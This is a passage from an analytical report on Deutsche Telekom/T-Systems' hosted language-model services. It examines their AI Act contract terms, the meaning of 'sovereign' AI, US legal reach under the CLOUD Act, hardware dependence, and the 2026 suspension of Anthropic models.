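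The contract bars customers from using the service in any way that would make it a high-risk system, or as a medical device, in particular for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. They also may not use results about a specific person for purposes that could have a legal or other material impact on that person, such as decisions on credit, education, employment or insurance. This clause goes beyond the high-risk category, since it can apply even when a human makes the decision and the model supplies only part of the basis. The section containing the clause opens with a reference to SmartChat, although it is in the contract for LLM Serving, so it is safer for customers to assume that it covers both.

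Telekom has a good legal reason for the high-risk ban, which protects it from having to help with someone else's high-risk project. The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that a customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider, but the original provider must cooperate and supply information. That duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out such a change.

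### Four uses, from opening hours to clinical notes

A town's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours is not high-risk. T-Systems advertises something similar, a "Sovereign citizen assistant". The town has to make clear that residents are talking to a machine, which is easy. The contract is harder to comply with because it requires customers to have a human assess the results "before using or forwarding" them, and nobody can do that when a chatbot replies immediately. Read literally, the clause rules out every live chatbot, including the customer service bots that T-Systems suggests on its product page. Telekom almost certainly doesn't intend this. A town could argue that thorough testing beforehand is enough, but it should get Telekom's agreement in writing.

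Suppose the town now wants the model to assess who qualifies for a benefit. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so Telekom's contract forbids it. The Commission excludes systems that only determine which case handler should receive an application, because they don't evaluate the applicant. The model could therefore send a housing benefit application to the right desk. But if it added a note that the applicant's income seemed too high, it would have started to evaluate eligibility, and the contract would not allow the caseworker to use the note.

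Using AI to screen job applicants is also high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Employment*, and can remain so even when a human makes the final choice. The Act makes exceptions for systems with little influence on a decision, but the Commission says these don't cover a matching system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. An HR department may have the model draft a job advertisement. Using AI to target the advertisement at particular people is on the high-risk list, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

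Telekom's contract forbids customers from using results about a person for employment decisions, whether or not the AI Act classes that use as high-risk. On a fair reading of the Act, nothing legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027, so until then the contract is stricter than the Act on this point.

The hardest case is the "AI scribe for clinical notes" that T-Systems advertises, which listens to consultations, pulls context from patient records and drafts the notes. If the software only writes down what doctor and patient said, it is documenting a treatment, which is arguably not a medical purpose under the contract. If it suggests a diagnosis or warns about a drug, it clearly has a medical purpose. Selecting context from the patient's record falls between the two, because the selection can influence what the doctor notices.

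Even a plain transcript may conflict with the clause on personal results, because a clinical note is about a specific person and the next doctor will read it before making a medical decision. T-Systems does not say that the scribe runs on AI Foundation Services, so it may come with a different contract. A clinic should find out which contract applies before buying the scribe, and should not build its own on LLM Serving under the standard terms.

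### The reply for Telekom

Telekom's best reply is that most work in regulated sectors is ordinary office work. A hospital compares suppliers' offers, an insurer's programmers write code, and a ministry translates reports, none of which is high-risk. The utilities in the Thüga network run critical infrastructure, where AI that serves as a safety component is high-risk. But the Omnibus's narrower definition of a safety component excludes software that only assists users or makes a service more efficient, so an assistant that searches operating manuals should not count as high-risk.

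Telekom's standard terms give precedence to agreements on specific services or products, so a large customer could try to negotiate an exception to the ban on high-risk systems. T-Systems describes the service as "not designed or permitted" for such systems, however, and even with an exception the customer would need documentation and test results from Telekom and probably from the model's maker.

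The reply holds for regulated organisations but not for their most heavily regulated tasks. For example, a hospital can use the service under the standard contract for administration, but not for diagnosis. T-Systems claims more than that in its heading, which refers to regulated *work*.

### Who answers for the output

The AI Act promise also doesn't guarantee correct answers, so Telekom could keep it even if a model invented a paragraph of building law. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems, which the contract excludes, but not from ordinary office chatbots.

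Telekom states in the contract that it neither controls nor influences the results and, as far as the law permits, is not responsible for them. This is broadly fair for LLM Serving, where the customer chooses the model and writes the instructions. It fits SmartChat less well, because T-Systems built the search that selects the passages given to the model. T-Systems also advertises "in-built safety guardrails", which must influence the results to work.

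The customer must have people check the results for correctness and suitability, and must not base decisions on them alone. This checking can cost far more than the service itself. Generating 20 million output tokens a month on GPT-OSS 120B costs €13 at list price. If all of that output is text for people to read, it comes to roughly 14 million words. Reading it once at 240 words a minute takes about 970 hours, the monthly working time of six full-time employees.

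## What "sovereign" means here

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines "sovereign", so T-Systems has more freedom with this word than with the other two claims. Tim Höttges, Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, equates sovereignty with control over data, processes and the use of technology. In the company's *Medienbriefing Digitale Souveränität*, a press briefing from a trade fair in Cologne, he adds that he does not mean protectionism or "Germanness".

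Telekom's case for German-hosted AI rests on three premises:

1. Europe depends on foreign AI.
2. This dependence exposes European data and operations to decisions made elsewhere.
3. A German operator on German soil removes the exposure.

Ferri Abolhassan, the head of T-Systems, argues for all three. In *What German companies need now*, he writes that dependence on non-European providers "is real – and it is growing". In an article on Telekom's Munich data centre, he concedes that the United States and China dominate generative models, and warns that anyone who processes critical production data outside Europe "gives up strategic control". As a remedy, he proposes infrastructure that Telekom builds and sells.

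That commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Höttges is fairly open about it. He said Telekom wants a planned, much larger AI data centre for Germany, provided the company can make money with it. But the third premise is the weakest, and the argument needs it to get from a worry about Europe to a reason to buy from Telekom.

### Five questions about a model

"Sovereign" can refer to where the servers are, who runs them, whose laws apply to the operator, who makes the chips and software, or who made the model. The same product can be sovereign in some of these senses and not in others. Telekom's briefing uses similar categories, but it adds the difficulty of switching providers and leaves out who made the model.

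| | GPT-OSS 120B | Mistral Medium 3, July 2026 | GLM 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Germany | Google decides, may be worldwide | Germany |
| Operator | Telekom | Google | Telekom |
| Law that reaches the operator | German and EU law, US law in limited cases | US and EU law | German and EU law, US law in limited cases |
| Chips and cloud software | Partly foreign | Largely American | Partly foreign |
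| Maker of the model | OpenAI, US | Mistral, France | Zhipu, China |

A town hall that wants to keep residents' letters away from American companies is therefore better off with the American GPT-OSS 120B than with the French Mistral Medium 3.

### Chinese models on German servers

T-Systems also lists the Chinese models GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen among those Telekom runs in Germany. Local hosting solves two of the problems people associate with Chinese AI. First, the developers don't receive customers' text, because an open-weight model is a file of numbers that can't send data by itself, and Telekom's software controls where the text goes. Second, neither the developers nor the Chinese government can switch the models off, because Telekom has its own copies. GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.6 have permissive licences, so Telekom can keep running them whatever happens to relations with China.

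Hosting a model in Germany does not change its behaviour, so a model that training has made evasive about Taiwan or prone to writing insecure code will remain so. T-Systems' certificates cover the servers, and its trust page gives no test results for the models. These risks hardly matter when summarising a letter about parking permits, but a ministry that wants a briefing on China, or a utility that wants code for its control systems, should run its own tests first.

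Telekom also does not control future versions of the models. Because the catalogue changes quickly, the service depends on a steady supply of new models from companies that have no obligation to Telekom. If Zhipu stopped publishing its models, Telekom's customers would keep the last version, which is much better than losing access overnight, but they would gradually fall behind. The same applies to GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma.

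### The "AI shutdown"

On 28 October 2026, the German trade magazine *manage it* published an article titled *KI-Abschaltung entlarvt Europas digitale Verwundbarkeit* ("AI shutdown exposes Europe's digital vulnerability"). The shutdown it described had happened in June, when two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled them for all customers the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that this narrow finding justified a recall. The government lifted the restrictions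 after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

The shutdown is the best evidence for Telekom's second premise, and T-Systems' consulting arm, Detecon, used it within weeks. *AI sovereignty* (Krämer and Nabhan, 2026) called it "a warning shot" and blamed reliance on a single point of control. American customers lost the models too, so the problem was less specifically European than the German headline suggests. But European customers have even less influence than American ones over a decision made in Washington.

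Buying through Telekom would not have kept Fable 5 available. T-Systems listed it in the July contract as a third-party model, and requests to a model fail once its maker has disabled it.

If the US government went further and ordered American companies to stop serving Europe, the GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4 models on AI Foundation Services would stop working. GPT-OSS and Gemma also come from American companies, but they would continue because Telekom holds copies. A customer could switch to one of them by changing the model name in its software and keep using the same interface. Krämer and Nabhan recommend this kind of intermediate layer, and it is an advantage over a direct contract with OpenAI. It only helps if the replacement can do the job, so a customer that can't tolerate an interruption should choose and test a Telekom-operated fallback beforehand.

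### How far American law reaches

A foreign government might also want to read the data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* notes that these providers include mobile phone companies.

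The law settled a dispute over emails that a Microsoft subsidiary stored in Ireland. Microsoft had argued that an American warrant did not extend to Irish servers, and the Supreme Court dropped the case after Congress passed the Act. Similarly, Microsoft runs GPT-6.2 Astra in Sweden, but if it retains any of a customer's text there, the location does not protect that text from an American order.

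In an opinion for Germany's interior ministry, legal scholars at the University of Cologne concluded that control over the data matters more than the location of the server, and that American courts can make a US parent company obtain data from its European subsidiary. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reported that the opinion became public through a freedom of information request.

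Telekom's structure is the reverse. The parent is German and owns a majority of the American company, T-Mobile US. The scholars call it "less clear" whether an order can reach a parent or sister company. They don't discuss Telekom, so what follows extends their reasoning to it.

Much of it favours Telekom. In Daimler v. Bauman (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to let a Californian court hear a case against the German carmaker over events in Argentina merely because a Daimler subsidiary sold cars in California. The scholars infer that owning an American subsidiary does not by itself expose a European parent to every kind of claim in US courts. T-Mobile US would have to hand over data under its own control, but there is no obvious reason to think it controls T-Systems' servers in Germany. Telekom also does not permanently store prompts, so it would have little to hand over.

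However, a company's business with Americans can be enough for a US court to hear a case about that business. A federal appeals court allowed an American company to sue Scrutinizer, a German software firm, in the United States. Scrutinizer had no American office but had won 156 American customers through its website. By that reasoning, T-Systems would be more exposed over an American customer's data than over a German town's. A separate presidential order allows US intelligence agencies to collect data abroad without the operator's help, by exploiting security flaws. Good security helps defend against this, but German ownership does not.

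T-Mobile US also gives the US government leverage over Deutsche Telekom that doesn't depend on a court. The two companies spent more than $11 million on lobbying in Washington in a year, according to The Washington Times (2026), in an article hostile to Telekom's support for European digital sovereignty. The spending shows how much the group has at stake with the government its German customers are worried about, though it isn't evidence that Telekom would give up customer data.

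An American order would have a much harder time reaching T-Systems than Microsoft or Google, but Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereignty*, a page on its public cloud website, goes too far in stating that access by foreign governments, including under the CLOUD Act, "is not possible". Telekom also lets cloud customers hold their own encryption keys, which protects stored files. However, a language model ordinarily needs readable text, so the keys do little to protect a prompt while the model is processing it.

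Experts disagree about how much weight the legal risk deserves. Writing about Microsoft 365, three German lawyers cited by heise online argue that the abstract possibility of American access does not make a provider unreliable under data protection law. If these lawyers are right, many customers can lawfully use American providers, and they would choose Telekom's sovereignty out of preference rather than legal need.

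### Nvidia chips in Munich

Telekom opened the Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February 2026, with nearly 10,000 Nvidia chips. Existing customers were using just over a third of its capacity at the time (Kühn, *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*). By November, Abolhassan called it "sold out". Telekom spent about €1 billion on the first stage and will double the number of chips for nearly €250 million (Bernhard, *Ausverkauft*). It has not said exactly how many chips it will add or when they will arrive. Abolhassan also said that one class of chip was harder to sell than the other, so some chips may still have been unsold.

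The demand suggests that companies will pay for computing power in Germany. Siemens and Daimler Truck are among the users. But the expansion ties Telekom more closely to an American supplier. In a trade fair factsheet, Deutsche Telekom (2026) advertised "Hyperscaler power without dependency" and "cutting-edge NVIDIA technology" in the same line. The September briefing states more openly that the chips come from the United States, while operation and data processing take place in Germany.

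This dependence is milder than relying on Microsoft for GPT-6. Nvidia doesn't run the data centre or receive the customers' prompts. If the United States banned exports of Nvidia chips to Germany, the installed ones should keep working, but Telekom would have trouble replacing them or adding more, and the damage would grow over the years.

### From Teuken to SOOFI

T-Systems launched Teuken-7B in 2024 as a boost for digital sovereignty but has since dropped it from the regular catalogue. With 7 billion parameters, compared with roughly 120 billion for GPT-OSS 120B, it was presumably hard to sell once stronger open-weight models arrived. Its removal weakened the sovereignty argument, because only one of the six text-generating models that Telekom operated under the July contract, Mistral Small 4, came from a European company, while three were American and two Chinese.

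The intended successor is SOOFI, short for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models. German research institutions and two start-ups are developing it with federal funding and aim for about 100 billion parameters. Leibniz University Hannover awarded Deutsche Telekom a contract worth tens of millions of euros to supply the computing power. The company set aside more than 1,000 of its Munich chips, about a tenth of those in the original data centre, for the project from March 2026.

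SOOFI was still in training in November and is not among the models T-Systems listed in December. If it succeeds, Telekom could offer a large German-made model alongside the French Mistral Small 4, which it already runs in Germany, but the chips would still be Nvidia's. Size alone won't make SOOFI competitive, and Teuken, which was short-lived, shows that customers and hosts don't keep a model because of where it was made.

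### Who certifies sovereignty?

The European Commission has tried to make sovereignty measurable. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework scores cloud services on 48 criteria in eight categories, including legal jurisdiction, supply chain and technology. It also assigns assurance levels, such as SEAL-2 for data sovereignty, SEAL-3 for technological autonomy and SEAL-4 for full sovereignty. The Commission used the framework to award a €180 million contract to four providers in April, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

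T Cloud Public appears to have no official rating. The software company Abilian has published an unofficial one under the cloud's old name, with SEAL-3 in four categories and SEAL-2 in the other four. Each category seems to get the level of its weakest criterion, and the main weakness is software from the Chinese company Huawei at the core of the platform. Abilian also notes that Huawei has no access to the running systems and only advises by video conference. This limits the risk to data, but the platform still depends on Huawei.

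This rating is only a starting point for questions. Part of the evidence about Huawei dates from 2016. On another page, Abilian gives T-Systems the highest level for protection from foreign laws, assuming it has no link outside the EU through which a foreign authority could compel it. Telekom's stake in T-Mobile US makes that doubtful. Telekom claims in the trade fair factsheet to have mitigated "all software dependency risks" in T Cloud Public. A buyer should ask which software Telekom still licenses from Huawei and how long the cloud could run without it. CCS Insight's *T Cloud Public* makes the general point that providers earn credibility in this market with "audit-ready proof".

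The German government has become a major customer. On 19 May 2026 the federal digital ministry signed a contract for an AI cloud with T-Systems and SVA, another German IT company. The contract is worth up to €249.6 million over up to four years, and six bidders submitted offers, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Cloud und GovTech*. It covers a platform for AI applications and environments with graphics processors. Cornelißen calls the cloud sovereign, but the award data he reports cover price and procedure, not the requirements a provider had to meet for the cloud to count as sovereign. The contract shows that T-Systems can win a large public tender against competition, but it can't replace a sovereignty rating, particularly one of AI Foundation Services.

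A second public contract, worth up to €250 million, shows how loosely the state itself distinguishes sovereign cloud services from others. Public-sector projects can order cloud services through the IT company Bechtle from a single portal. Deutsche Telekom (2026) presented its own inclusion as strengthening the state's digital sovereignty, but the portal also offers services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

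### The capability gap

Deutsche Telekom says companies must either use powerful foreign AI and accept that sensitive data end up abroad, or do without it and lose speed and competitiveness. Telekom says its German infrastructure is meant to resolve this dilemma, but it has not yet done so for language models. The strongest models in the catalogue, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, are closed third-party models that Telekom can't host itself.

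Neither more German chips nor better cloud software will close that gap. Deutsche Telekom expects T Cloud Public to match the hyperscalers by the end of 2026, but only in core functions such as storage and networking. In the Bitkom survey that Telekom quotes, 43 per cent of companies said no European cloud was equivalent for their needs, and 37 per cent would accept drawbacks in functions, convenience or cost in exchange for a specially protected German cloud.

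How much a customer gives up depends on the task. A smaller model may summarise letters well but fail at a long programming job. The customer can find out by running both models on a sample of its own work, with invented or anonymised data. The dilemma disappears for any task the Telekom-operated model does well enough, but for other tasks the customer faces the same choice it would have faced without Telekom.
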